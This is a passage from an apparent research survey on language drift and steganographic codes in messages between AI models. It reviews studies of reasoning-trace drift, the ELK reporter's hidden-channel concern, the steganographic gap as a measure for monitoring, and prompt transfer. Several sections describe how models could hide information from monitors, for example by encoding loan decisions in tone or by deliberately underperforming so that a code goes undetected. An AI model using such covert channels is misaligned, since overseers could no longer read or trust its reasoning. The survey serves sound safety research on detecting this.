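The sender also has trouble with rare words. For "a man in a harness climbing a rock wall", it wrote "a man that the datawall of the datad". In a small comparison, people who could see the French source preferred its English to that of plain training 88% of the time, but did not clearly prefer it to the English from before the game.

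### A fluent listener as the only teacher

If a fixed listener holds language roughly in place, perhaps a fluent one could also teach it. Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards*, tried this as a model of how children learn to speak. A small language model, the speaker, read a passage and wrote a summary. A frozen question-answering model read only the summary and answered a question about the passage. The speaker's reward was the overlap between that answer and the correct one. Some versions also had a penalty, for example for length:

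score = (1 − λ) · (overlap with the correct answer) − λ · (length of summary / length of passage)

Before training, the researchers tested the listener on damaged text. Scrambling words or cutting chunks from a passage lowered the listener's accuracy, so the reward contained some information about grammar. Removing all the common function words, such as "the" and "of", made only a minor difference.

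Without a penalty, the speaker's summaries grew from about half the length of the passage to more than 70%, and resembled it more closely. With a strong length penalty, the speaker wrote telegraphically, dropping function words that added length but little reward. This change was much weaker when the penalty instead depended on how low a probability the listener assigned to the summary. Grammar did not improve on either of the two tests, and a speaker trained largely from scratch soon produced nonsense.

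The models were small and were fine-tuned for only 240 steps, so longer training might give better results. Still, the result is consistent with the one from the cartoon-scene game. Training with a fluent consumer can reduce errors that confuse the consumer, but it has no effect on errors that don't prevent the consumer from understanding the message.

### Drift in recent language models

Most of this evidence comes from networks far smaller than current language models. Recent reports of drift in large models mostly concern reasoning traces. A model writes these for itself, so the writer and reader share weights and learn together, much like a speaker with a joint listener. *Convention for One* (2026) similarly argues that one person can form conventions that coordinate their past and future selves.

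*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) collects several cases of reasoning that departs from ordinary language. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, mixed English and Chinese, and a penalty for mixing made it more readable but less accurate. A trace from OpenAI's GPT-5 contains the lines "But forging above" and "Ear illusions". In a 2025 study that the paper cites, removing the unreadable passages from models' reasoning considerably lowered performance, which suggests that the models were using them.

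Sullivan and Koller also offer a mathematical account. They define drift as the average KL divergence between the probabilities with which people would write a given piece of reasoning and answer, P, and the model's probabilities, π:

LD(π) = E[ KL( P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x) ) ]

They prove that training on correct answers alone puts no upper limit on this quantity, because the reward ignores the reasoning. Imitating a fixed set of examples does limit it. They also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach, and conclude that better performance may require giving up readable reasoning.

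That conclusion is stronger than the proof supports. The definition of drift covers answers as well as reasoning, so a model also drifts by being right more often than people. Suppose people get a question right 90% of the time, whatever working they write, and a model writes exactly the same working as they do. If the model is wrong once in a thousand tries, its drift is 0.37. If it is wrong once in a million, its drift is 1.06. Drift grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero, even though the reasoning is still in ordinary English. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the divergence can come entirely from the answers, but reply that on problems too hard for people, human-like working followed by right answers would mean that the working had changed its meaning. That may be so for some problems, but they have not yet tested the claim by experiment.

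Sullivan and Koller tested a narrower question, whether reinforcement learning makes a model's reasoning harder for other models to follow. They trained each of three small models on school mathematics ten times, five by reinforcement learning and five by imitating written solutions. Other models then read part of each reasoning trace, without the question, and guessed its final answer. For Llama and Gemma, traces from reinforcement learning were harder to follow. For Qwen there was almost no difference. Qwen could already solve many of the problems and mostly had to learn to stop after answering, so Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift comes with learning something new.

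Separate runs of Llama and Gemma were also worse at following each other's traces after reinforcement learning than after imitation, which suggests that the runs had drifted in different directions. We would expect this in a signalling game with many equally good codes. But the comparison models had just trained on human-written solutions, so part of the difference may come from imitation making traces more conventional.

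Messages between language models can also drift away from ordinary language. *GlossoGen* (2026) places agents with different information in an emergency-response game where time is short. In its example, the agents use standard English in round 1 and a new language by round 13. The published samples from Advisor Models, where the models receiving the messages were frozen, are in plain English, but there are only a few of them.

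The remedies from 2019 and 2020 mostly try to keep messages close to human text. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) tests meaning directly. It shows agents the same events, checks whether they apply a term in the same way, and certifies the terms on which they rarely disagree. Agents then reason only with certified terms, which reduced disagreement by 72–96% in simulations and by 51% with fine-tuned language models. Repeating the tests can detect when a meaning has shifted. A test like this could catch "punk" if the other agents used the word normally. It would be less likely to catch "Mike has a hat", where each word keeps its usual meaning and the choice of sentence carries the private information.

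## Can the messages carry a hidden code?

Steganography is the hiding of information in ordinary-looking text. For example, people saw "Mike has a hat" as an ordinary caption that fitted both pictures, but one trained listener could tell from it which picture to choose. Steganography differs from an open leak, which any reader can use, and from most drifted text, which looks odd to everyone.

### What a code needs

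A code earns reward only if the consumer can decode it. When the consumer is fixed, the producer can't teach it a new code and can use only the associations it already has. If the producer found a phrase for every option that worked as well as "picture a calm harbour" did for C in the flight example, it would have a complete code built from the consumer's quirks.

A consumer that is being trained can learn a new code by accident. Suppose the producer happens to mention the weather slightly more often when the answer is B. The consumer can then raise its accuracy by favoring B whenever a message mentions the weather. Once it does, mentioning the weather raises the producer's reward on questions whose answer is B and lowers it on the others. Training therefore strengthens the link between the weather and B in the producer's messages, which makes the weather a better predictor for the consumer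 to use. If the two models share weights, a single update can change both how the code is written and how it is read.

Training must also give the producer an incentive to use a code, because stating the answer outright is easier to learn. That incentive exists when the trainer penalises plain statements, or when the message has to carry more information than would fit in plain words.

### A reporter that is useful to another AI

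Researchers described this problem in theory before they could test it on capable models. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI that guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. If a thief is going to tamper with the camera so that the picture looks fine, the AI may need to know this to predict the picture correctly. The problem is to train a "reporter" that reads the AI's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

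A good reporter would translate the information held in the AI, rather than report what it predicts a person watching the video would believe. Both methods give the same answers whenever people can check what happened, so training on those cases could produce either kind of reporter.

The Alignment Research Center, which published their report, then offered prizes for solutions. Its *ELK prize results* (2022) describes a popular proposal that closely resembles training a producer on a consumer's success. A second AI uses the reporter's answers to do a task, and the reporter earns a reward when those answers help. In the most common version, the task is to guess the first AI's activations, the numbers inside its network. A reporter that mentions the theft should be more useful for this than one that leaves it out.

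The Center objected that the reporter could pass hidden messages instead. It could vary the phrasing of an answer without changing its meaning, and the second AI could learn to read the variations. It could also give arbitrary answers to questions that people can't settle, and use its choices as a code. The Center thought these channels were available in essentially every case, so it gave only an honourable mention to proposals defeated by them.

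Some entrants tried to close the channels by stripping out variations in wording, or by requiring all the answers to fit together. The Center replied that a reporter could still encode information by choosing among complete, consistent stories, since a story can include details that no observation contradicts, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. Questions about the moon are easy to ban, but where tampering is possible, many relevant details are just as hard to check. This argument shows that the reward permits a code, but doesn't establish that training would find one. The Center acknowledged that such a code might be too hard to compute in practice, and awarded prizes to proposals that only this objection defeated.

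A different problem arises when a person, rather than a second AI, uses the answers. The Center points out that a person can predict the video very well from a story in which the world works as they expect, even if the story is false.

*Note taking without hidden messages*, a proposal prompted by the same problem, uses two networks. Each will probably develop its own hidden code, so training one network to write notes like the other's should favour what their notes have in common, which is ordinary language. This works only if the two codes are different.

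### Measuring what an outside reader misses

Traditional tests for steganography compare a suspicious text with a sample of innocent ones and look for statistical differences. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) argue that this is circular for text written by language models, because nobody can collect an innocent sample without already knowing which texts contain a code. They instead look at what readers do with the text, since a private code should make it more helpful to a reader who knows the code than to one who doesn't.

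Let Z be the message, X whatever else the reader has, such as the question, and Y the right answer. The usable information in Z is:

I = max E[ u(Y, d(X, Z)) ] − max E[ u(Y, d(X)) ]

Here d is a way of turning the available information into an answer, and u scores that answer, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each maximum is over all the ways this reader can turn that information into an answer. With 1-or-0 scoring, I is how much the message raises the reader's accuracy when the reader makes the best use of it.

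Anwar and colleagues calculate this for a receiver, which may know the code, and for a sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't. The steganographic gap is the difference, and the normalised gap is the share of the receiver's benefit that the sentinel misses:

Δ = I_rec − I_sen

Δ̃ = 1 − I_sen / I_rec

The three messages about the flight show how this works. The training consumer is the receiver and the other consumer is the sentinel, with the same accuracies as before. Suppose that both would be right 25% of the time with no message.

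| Message | Receiver's benefit (points) | Sentinel's benefit (points) | Gap | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States a relevant fact | 65 | 60 | 5 | 0.08 |
| Names the option | 65 | 65 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses an irrelevant phrase | 65 | 0 | 65 | 1 |

Naming the option hides nothing, so it produces no gap. The harbour phrase produces the largest possible normalised gap, even though it works through a quirk and nobody set up a code. A gap can also appear because the sentinel is too weak to follow an honest message. Anwar and colleagues therefore recommend several sentinels, since a gap that remains even with very capable sentinels is better evidence of a code.

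The researchers describe current models' steganographic abilities as nascent, so they tested the measure on text they had encoded themselves. In the simplest test, a receiver read ordinary reasoning while a sentinel read the same reasoning with some of the words in a simple cipher. When both were the same 14-billion-parameter model, the normalised gap rose from 0 with no words in cipher to 1 with all of them. A 3-billion-parameter sentinel produced negative gaps when few words were in cipher, because it benefited more from the reasoning than the larger model did.

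Another test used models that had learned through reinforcement learning to write codewords for heads and tails while tracking a coin. One model used two codewords, and another used those two plus two more. When the two-codeword model was the receiver, a sentinel that knew no codewords had a normalised gap of 0.70. When the four-codeword model was the receiver, the same sentinel had a gap of 0.92, but a sentinel that knew two of the four had a gap of only 0.29. The sentinel was missing two codewords in both the 0.70 and the 0.29 case, so the number of unknown codewords does not predict the gap. A reader who knows half of a code can probably work out much of the rest. When a sentinel was made to reason for longer, its gap also narrowed and it identified the codewords more often.

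In a third test, Anwar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in a cipher. The gap grew with training, but it was smaller for sentinels based on GPT-4.1 than for those based on GPT-5, a newer model. The researchers suggest that models from the same family may share tendencies that help them decode each other's text, or that GPT-5's stricter safeguards may have made it less able to decode the cipher. If the first explanation is right, the gap measured with a closely related sentinel will understate how much other readers miss.

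The test most like producer training used loan applications. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote a summary of each one, then predicted the decision from the summary alone. In the artificial dataset, English applicants were always rejected and Welsh applicants always accepted. The reward favoured a negative tone for English applicants and a positive one for Welsh applicants, and penalised any mention of nationality. The model reached about 90% accuracy, compared with 70% for the legitimate rule, which was whether income exceeded expenses.

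These summaries gave the answer in a hidden code, but the code wasn't private. The original Qwen model, without any of this training, also reached 88% accuracy when it read them. Because it did worse than the trained model without the summaries, it benefited about twice as much from them, which made the normalised gap −1. A gap of zero or less therefore suggests only that the receiver has no private advantage, not that the message gives good grounds for its answer. Anwar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with this task in which much longer training turned the public code into a private one.

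The size of the gap depends on the readers' task. When the researchers enciphered the words but not the numbers, sentinels could still use the reasoning to answer maths questions, so the gap was close to zero. The gap was large when the task was to spot remarks about being tested, which the researchers had inserted into the text. An auditor who chooses the wrong task can therefore miss a code completely.

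Estimating the best use of a message is also difficult. Researchers mostly do it by prompting, and a poorly prompted sentinel can make an innocent message look coded. A receiver that is poorly prompted or deliberately underperforms can make a real code go undetected. If models become better at using codes, harmless-looking text could carry information that a monitor misses.

### Answering from the reasoning alone

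In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) trained a model in conditions where a code could easily develop, because the same model writes and reads the message and both abilities change during training. "Markovian" means that the next step depends only on the current state. Here the state is the model's written reasoning, which the model must use to predict the answer after the question is removed.

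The researchers wanted reasoning that the answer really depends on. Models often reach the same answer even when someone alters their reasoning, because they can still look back at the question. A training step for Llama 3.1 8B, the main model, goes like this:

1. The model reads a question and writes several versions of its reasoning, each up to a fixed length. For GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the limit is 100 tokens (words or parts of words).
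2. A frozen copy of the original model writes one version for comparison.
3. The trainer removes the question. Each model then assigns a probability to the right answer, given only its own reasoning.
4. A method based on GRPO updates the model, with a KL penalty measured against the frozen copy.

The reward for each version is:

R = ln π(answer | reasoning) − ln π₀(answer | reasoning₀)

Here π is the model in training and π₀ is the frozen copy. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 and the copy gives it 0.1, the reward is ln 6, or about 1.8.

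With a fixed consumer, the reward for a given message does not depend on the weights in training. Here it does, so the gradient has an additional term:

∇E[R] = E[ R · ∇ ln π(reasoning | question) + ∇R ]

The term with the product is the usual policy gradient. The additional term, ∇R, trains the model as the consumer of its own reasoning, making it better at getting the right answer from what it wrote.

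The table compares the result with the untrained model and with a version that could still see the question when it answered.

| Test | Untrained | Reasoning only | Reasoning and question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 19.6% | 57.1% | 63.3% |
| SVAMP (simpler word problems) | 18.0% | 42.3% | 43.3% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 36.1% | 79.9% | 78.6% |
| MMLU (many academic subjects) | 21.4% | 55.5% | 68.7% |
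| Adding fifteen numbers | 1.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% |

Removing the question lowered scores by an average of 3.6 points, and most of that drop came from MMLU. Some of the improvement over the untrained model probably came from learning to use the limited space. In one addition problem, the untrained model filled all of its space with general advice about adding numbers. The trained model kept a running total and wrote "The answer is 761".

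The additional gradient term helped on average but not on GSM8K, where the model reached 62.2% without it. The version trained without the term could still have developed a code, because it used the same weights for writing and reading, so changes to its writing could also affect its reading.

Viteri and colleagues accept that the model could, in principle, solve a problem while reading it and hide the answer in its message. They give three reasons why this is unlikely. The KL penalty discourages unusual text, and gradient descent tends to find natural-language reasoning more easily than a code. The model also can't solve a hard problem just by reading it, so it needs the written steps to work out the answer.

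The KL penalty is weaker protection than this suggests, because a code can consist of choices among ordinary sentences. Suppose a question has four options and the original model would use any of four wordings equally often. If the trained model chooses the wording according to which option is right, the KL divergence is ln 4, or 1.39. With a penalty weight of 0.1, this lowers the reward by 0.14. For a consumer that has learned the code, the probability of the right answer can rise from 0.25 to nearly 1, which adds almost 1.39 to the reward. The method rescales rewards during training, so the exact ratio varies, but the penalty for a small code is still small.

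A better reason to expect no code is that the model didn't need one, since nothing in the reward discouraged it from writing "The answer is 761". In the loan experiment, by contrast, mentioning nationality carried a penalty, and the model learned to use tone instead.

The researchers also damaged the reasoning, for example by deleting words or changing characters. Across the five tests, this lowered the model's accuracy by an average of 8.9 points more than it lowered the accuracy of the version that could see the question. The model clearly relied on the text, but it could still have been reading a hidden code, because random damage could destroy a code as well as the ordinary meaning.

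Viteri and colleagues' main evidence against a private code is a test with other models. They took the reasoning Llama wrote for GSM8K at different points in its training, gave it to Mistral, Phi-3.5 Mini and GPT-2, and measured the probability each model assigned to the right answer. These probabilities rose as Llama's reward rose. GPT-2 is a much smaller model from 2019, and they argue that it could not decode sophisticated steganography. Mistral's reasoning about Wikipedia articles, which was meant to help predict the text that came next, also became more useful to Llama.

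This is good evidence that much of the content is public, but it doesn't show that all of it is. Every curve would still rise if a message contained both open reasoning that helps every reader and a private signal that helps only Llama. Detecting the signal would require comparing how much each reader benefits, as in the steganographic gap. And if the reasoning states the answer, even GPT-2 can benefit by copying it.

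The test could also miss a code that the models share. Language models learn from similar collections of text, so they may have many of the same associations. The original Qwen model, for example, could read the tone of the loan summaries without any special training. Including GPT-2 helps rule out a complicated code, but a simple association might work on GPT-2 as well. If people didn't share that association, the code would be hidden from them but still pass the test. Viteri and colleagues leave studies with human readers to future work. They also note that reasoning can be sufficient for an answer without describing how the model reached it.

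### Text that rebuilds a model's internal state

A maths answer fits in a few words, so a model can write it down. In the contest entrants' proposal, the messages had to carry much more information, because the second AI had to guess the first one's activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) trained language models on a similar task. One model, the verbalizer, describes a set of activations in text, and another, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activations from the text alone. Reinforcement learning trains the verbalizer to write descriptions that make the reconstruction accurate, and the reconstructor learns alongside it.

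The researchers measure success as the share of variance explained, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average. Their systems for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8. The descriptions were useful in safety audits, where they helped explain, for example, why a model sometimes answered English questions in Russian.

The reconstruction objective doesn't require readable text, and the two models start as copies of the same model and learn together. In some early runs, the text became garbled even as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues now train both models on summaries by Claude before reinforcement learning, and also use a KL penalty.

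The researchers tested for hidden codes by changing the wording of the descriptions but not their meaning. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their points or translating them into French reduced the variance explained only slightly, and this drop did not grow during training. The verbalizer therefore did not seem to encode much hidden information in its phrasing, as the Alignment Research Center's simplest objection had suggested it might. The researchers still think that enough reinforcement learning would probably lead to steganography.

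Paraphrasing can't rule out a code in the choice of claims, because a good paraphrase keeps the claims. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) describes a relevant experiment. The researchers trained two systems for Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's published code. One started from Claude's ordinary guesses about what the model might be thinking as it read a text, and the other from guesses that Claude made deliberately false. Claude then judged how many of the claims in the resulting descriptions fitted the text.

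| Starting guesses | Variance explained, before and after reinforcement learning | Claims that fitted the text, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 → 0.70 | 21% → 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 → 0.68 | 0.08% → 0.7% |

The system that started from false guesses eventually reconstructed the activations almost as well as the other, although 99.3% of its claims were wrong. One of the two explanations the researchers suggest is that the false claims might vary with the original text in a regular way that the reconstructor learns to decode. That would be close to the Center's worry about a reporter that makes up answers and uses them as a code.

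Alternatively, the reconstructor may get most of what it needs from the last word of the text, which Claude almost always quoted correctly even when it was making things up. A system trained on only the final paragraph of Claude's usual guesses, which is about the last word, reached 0.67. Earlier work also found that removing the other paragraphs barely affected reconstruction. The evidence favours this explanation but doesn't rule out a code in the false claims.

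The experiment used a small model and a fifth as many documents as Anthropic's setup for that model. Anthropic's system for Claude Opus 4.6 was considerably more truthful, with 64% of its claims about general themes and 24% of its claims about specific details fitting the text. But its reconstructions scored 0.61 for accuracy, lower than the small model's, so accurate reconstruction is a poor guide to whether a description is true.

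## Do the messages help only the model they were trained on?

A producer trained against one fixed consumer has thousands of chances to learn what that consumer responds to. Some of what it learns helps other readers too. If the consumer often overlooks that Madrid's clocks are an hour ahead of Lisbon's, the producer learns to mention it, which helps any reader that overlooks the same fact. But the producer may also learn to exploit a quirk of the consumer, such as its reaction to "picture a calm harbour", which does nothing for readers that don't share it.

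### The transfer ratio

The obvious check is to try the messages on a held-out consumer, a model or person that played no part in training. The transfer ratio is the held-out consumer's gain divided by the training consumer's gain:

T = (h₁ − h₀) / (c₁ − c₀)

Here c₀ and c₁ are the training consumer's accuracy without and with the messages, and h₀ and h₁ are the held-out consumer's. In the flight example, suppose again that both consumers are right 25% of the time without a message. The ratio is 60/65, or 0.92, for the fact about time zones and 0 for the harbour phrase. It is 1 for naming the option, so a high ratio does not show whether a message leaks the answer.

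A low ratio doesn't prove that a message exploits a quirk. A consumer that already knows the time difference might be right 85% of the time without help. Telling it the time difference then adds nothing, so T is 0, just as it is for the harbour phrase. Distinguishing the two explanations requires testing consumers that don't know the time difference, because the fact will help them but the harbour phrase won't.

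Stronger consumer models also have less to gain. In *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs*, Sayana, Todi and Jash (2026) used GRPO to train a small Gemini model to write prompts for a frozen Gemini 2.5 Flash. One task was to find the first mistake in a step-by-step check of nested brackets. They then gave the prompts to a larger and a smaller Gemini model.

| Consumer | Alone | With the prompts | Transfer ratio | Share of errors removed |
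|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash (training) | 63.0% | 91.0% | – | 76% |
| Pro (larger) | 72.5% | 80.0% | 0.27 | 27% |
| Flash-Lite (smaller) | 42.5% | 47.5% | 0.18 | 9% |

Pro could have gained at most 27.5 points, and Flash 37. Comparing the shares of errors removed accounts for this, but only raises the ratio of Pro's gain to Flash's from 0.27 to 0.36. Pro also ended up below Flash, although it is the stronger model and started ahead. Sayana and colleagues conclude that the prompts teach general methods, and that Flash-Lite is too weak to carry them out. The results fit that conclusion, but the prompts could also be suited to Flash in particular. The test had fewer than 50 questions, so Pro's gain amounts to four questions at most.

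Where practical, it is fairer to compare with messages optimised for the held-out consumer itself, because both gains then have the same ceiling. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) makes this comparison for prompts that make a model's creative writing more varied. On a small Qwen model, prompts from Llama and Mistral models produced 64–67% of the gain in variety that the Qwen model's own prompts did.

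Models from one family can share quirks, which inflates the ratio. In *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?*, Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues (2023) searched for five-token prompts that would make older language models complete facts, such as where Dante was born. With prompts found using BERT-base, BERT-large reached 47.0% accuracy, close to the 49.5% it reached with its own. T5-large, which is from another family, reached 32.3% with the BERT-base prompts and 42.0% with its own.

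The ratio is also unreliable when the training gain is small. If the training consumer improved by one point, give or take one point, T could take almost any value, so it is best to report both gains alongside the ratio.

### Rewriting questions for a frozen reader

*Ask the Right Questions* (Buck, Bulian and colleagues, 2017) describes the clearest early case of a model adapting its messages to the one model that receives them. The team, at Google, trained a model to rewrite questions for BiDAF, a question-answering system that copies its answer from a set of text snippets. The questions were clues from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and the snippets came from Google searches.

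The rewriter began as a translation model that had learned to paraphrase English, first from United Nations documents in six languages and then from pairs of similar questions. During reinforcement learning, it rewrote a clue and the frozen BiDAF answered the new version. The reward was the F1 score, which measures the word overlap between that answer and the right one, here on a scale from 0 to 100. The trainers subtracted the average reward as a baseline and added a bonus for variety.

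Without the bonus, the rewriter could end up sending the same meaningless question every time. BiDAF is strongly biased toward text that looks like an answer, so it gets a fair number of clues right even when the question contains no useful information.

One clue was "Gandhi was deeply influenced by this count who wrote 'War and Peace'". The dataset removes capital letters and common words from the clue before it reaches BiDAF or the rewriter.

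| What BiDAF received | The Gandhi clue | F1 on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| The dataset's version | gandhi deeply influenced count wrote war peace | 34.6 |
| A rewrite before reinforcement learning | Who influenced count wrote war? | 31.0 |
| A rewrite after reinforcement learning | What is name gandhi gandhi influence wrote peace peace? | 36.8 |

Reinforcement learning added 5.8 points to the rewriter's score, but more than half of that only made up for the harm its fluent rewrites had done. The full system scored much higher, with an F1 of 45.6. It sent BiDAF 20 rewrites of each clue, and another trained network picked one of the answers. Most of this improvement came from sending many rewrites and selecting among the answers, since the rewriter without reinforcement learning reached 42.9 with its own selector.

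A follow-up by Buck, Bulian and colleagues (2018), *Analyzing Language Learned by an Active Question Answering Agent*, examined what the rewriter had learned to write. Of its top rewrites, 99.8% began with "What is name", a phrase that never occurred in the dataset's questions and opened only nine of the rewrites before reinforcement learning. The rewrites averaged 11.9 words, up from 6.3, and repeated words more often. One in eight contained variants of the same word, and some contained words that don't exist, such as "densey" for "dense".

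The way BiDAF works may explain each of these habits. Nearly all the answers are names of some kind, which may be why "What is name" helps. BiDAF matches words in the question against words in the snippets, so repeating an informative word creates more chances for a match, and adding a variant helps when the snippet uses another form. It also processes words letter by letter, so "densey" is still similar to "dense". The rewriter got worse at ordinary paraphrasing over the same period. On a test with picture captions, its overlap with human paraphrases fell from 11.4 to 8.6.

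Whether these are quirks depends on who else might read the questions. Search engines have long given extra weight to rare words and reduced words to their stems, so repeating "gandhi" might well help other systems that match words. "Densey" should help only a system that processes text as letters. A person would find either version harder to follow than the original clue. A quirk can therefore be specific to one model, to one type of model, or to models in general as opposed to people.

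### Gibberish that other models can use

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *RLPrompt*, found prompts that several models can use, though people can't read them. They trained a small network, inserted into a frozen language model, to write prompts of two or five tokens. In the main experiments, they used the same prompt for every example in a classification task, such as deciding whether film reviews were positive. The reward depended on the probability that another frozen model, RoBERTa-large, gave to the right label. The reward was much larger when that label was the most probable one, which discouraged prompts that made the model favour one label for every review.

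RoBERTa-large classified 92.5% of film reviews correctly with five-token prompts and 82.8% with a prompt written by a person. The five-token prompts were mostly gibberish. One used to make GPT-2 change the sentiment of a sentence read "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either". When Deng and colleagues restricted the network to fluent wording, it produced prompts like "I love my life (", and the score for preserving the sentence's content fell from 72.1 to 52.4.

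Such prompts seem to depend on the quirks of one model, so they might fail on others. Deng and colleagues tried two-token prompts for classifying the film reviews on seven models. The table shows the accuracy for the smallest and largest model in each family, where guessing would give 50%.

| Prompt trained on | Small RoBERTa | Large RoBERTa | Small GPT-2 | Large GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small RoBERTa | 78.5% | 77.2% | 65.5% | 59.8% |
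| Large RoBERTa | 76.8% | 90.7% | 68.8% | 78.8% |
| Small GPT-2 | 73.1% | 82.5% | 72.2% | 75.4% |
| Large GPT-2 | 69.0% | 87.8% | 65.5% | 88.1% |

Prompts trained on the large GPT-2 worked almost as well on the large RoBERTa, a different type of model from another company. They gained 37.8 points over a 50% baseline on RoBERTa and 38.1 on the GPT-2 they were trained on, a transfer ratio of 0.99. The ratio was only 0.41 on the small GPT-2, so model family mattered less here than model size. Prompts trained on smaller models often did as well or better on larger ones, while prompts trained on larger models lost much of their effect on smaller ones.

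A high transfer ratio doesn't prove that a message makes sense to people, because the models may share associations from similar training text. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed and McCabe (2023) started with ordinary prompts and searched for unintelligible ones that made a model behave in much the same way. These "evil twins" also worked on other models. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024), which reviews such work, notes that garbled prompts can transfer even to much larger models.

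### Prompts for current models

RoBERTa and GPT-2 date from 2019, and recent models are much better at following plain instructions. Most of the prompts in recent transfer studies come from search programs rather than a trained producer, but both methods select for whatever raises one model's score.

Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, optimised prompts for solving chess puzzles and then tested them on other models. Of 49 pairings of a prompt with a model it wasn't made for, 31 improved accuracy, 16 lowered it and two made no difference. The prompt made for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite produced the largest gain on its own model but lowered the accuracy of five of the seven others. The prompt made for Jev 1.13, one of the weakest players, improved all seven other models. It raised DeepSeek V4 Pro from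 14.5% to 17.6%, compared with the 16.3% DeepSeek averaged using prompts optimised for it by the best method.

Unlike the other models, Jev chooses from a list of legal moves and writes no text. Its prompt could not help by fixing the format of an answer, so perhaps only the chess advice could be improved. The comparison is slightly biased against transfer, because Lesort and colleagues chose each prompt by how accurate it made the model it was trained on, using the same test puzzles. This inflates the gain for that model.

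Other recent results are no more encouraging. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) swapped prompts among eleven models on a test of whether one text follows from another, and accuracy fell by an average of 1.4 points. The swapped prompts changed fewer than one answer in ten. In *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), prompts made for DeepSeek-V3 usually helped Llama 3.3 and GPT-4.1 too, but by less, and a few did worse than the starting prompt.

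There is also no simple rule for how model size affects transfer. *PMPO* (2025) concludes that prompts work best on the model they were made for, but in its results a Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 80.0% on a navigation task with its own prompt, and 85.2% and 86.0% with prompts from two larger Qwen models. On the smallest model in the study, prompts from other models did no better than its own. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) cut the worked examples in prompts down to the shortest version that was still effective. The version made for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model failed on all five other models, and one made for a 9-billion-parameter model transferred better than one made for a model eight times as large.

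The trained advisors described earlier did well by comparison, since they helped every new consumer, but gains can shrink when the consumer is much stronger. *Critique-RL* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter critic that helped a 72-billion-parameter model, though less than it helped smaller ones.

### Explanations fitted to one student

In *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?*, Saha, Hase and Bansal (2023) asked a teacher model to tailor its help to a particular student model. The teacher received no training and learned about the student from a few examples in its prompt. The student was Flan-T5-Large, which has 780 million parameters, and the teacher was a larger model from the same family. They tested the pair on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse.

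The student was right 58% of the time when it worked from its own explanations and 63% when it had the teacher's explanation for every question. Accuracy fell when the roles were reversed and the weaker model explained things to the stronger one.

Saha and colleagues then let the teacher decide which questions to explain. The teacher saw examples of how this student had answered with and without help, and for each new question it estimated the student's confidence in the right answer in both conditions:

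expected utility = (confidence with the teacher's explanation) − (confidence with the student's own)

The teacher explained the questions with the highest values first. The student's accuracy peaked at 71% when the teacher explained 40% of the questions, and fell back to 63% when it explained them all, because the teacher is sometimes wrong and can lead the student to a wrong answer on a question it would have got right. The 71% result depends on knowing the right answers, which the formula uses. When the teacher had to use its own answers instead, explaining a fifth of the questions brought the student within a percentage point of its accuracy with all of them explained.

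Tailoring the explanations themselves helped less. The teacher saw examples of human explanations that had corrected this student's wrong answers, while a comparison teacher saw human explanations picked at random. The tailored explanations added about two points when the teacher explained a fifth of the questions, and raised peak accuracy to 72.6%. With a larger pair of LLaMA models, the advantage was 2.4 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). So most of the benefit came from knowing when this student needed help, which depends on its weaknesses rather than its quirks. A stricter test of the wording would be to give the tailored explanations to a different student with the same weaknesses.

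A teacher can also use this knowledge of the student to lower its accuracy. When the teacher started with the questions where it predicted its explanations would help least, the student's accuracy had dropped to chance by the time the teacher had explained 60% of the questions. In a separate test, Saha and colleagues gave the teacher wrong answers and false explanations to imitate, and the student's accuracy was about two points lower than with honest messages.

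### Simulated students and real ones

Training often uses a language model in place of a person. The tutors described earlier learned by talking to a model told to act like a student, so what they learned may or may not transfer to teaching children.

Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, measured how closely such models resemble real students. They used about 1,900 online conversations between human tutors and middle-school students working on maths problems. A model read each conversation up to a certain point and wrote the student's next message, which the researchers compared with the student's actual message. The table shows three of their seven measures: whether both messages made the same kind of move (such as giving an answer or asking for information), whether both were right or both wrong, and, when the student made a mistake, whether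 the model made the same one.

| Simulated student | Same kind of move | Both right or both wrong | Same mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with simple instructions | 50% | 59% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5 mini, told how it would be scored | 58% | 59% | 0.9% |
| 8B Llama, trained on real conversations | 68% | 58% | 5.3% |
| GPT-4.1, given a summary of the student's behaviour | 51% | 68% | 18.7% |

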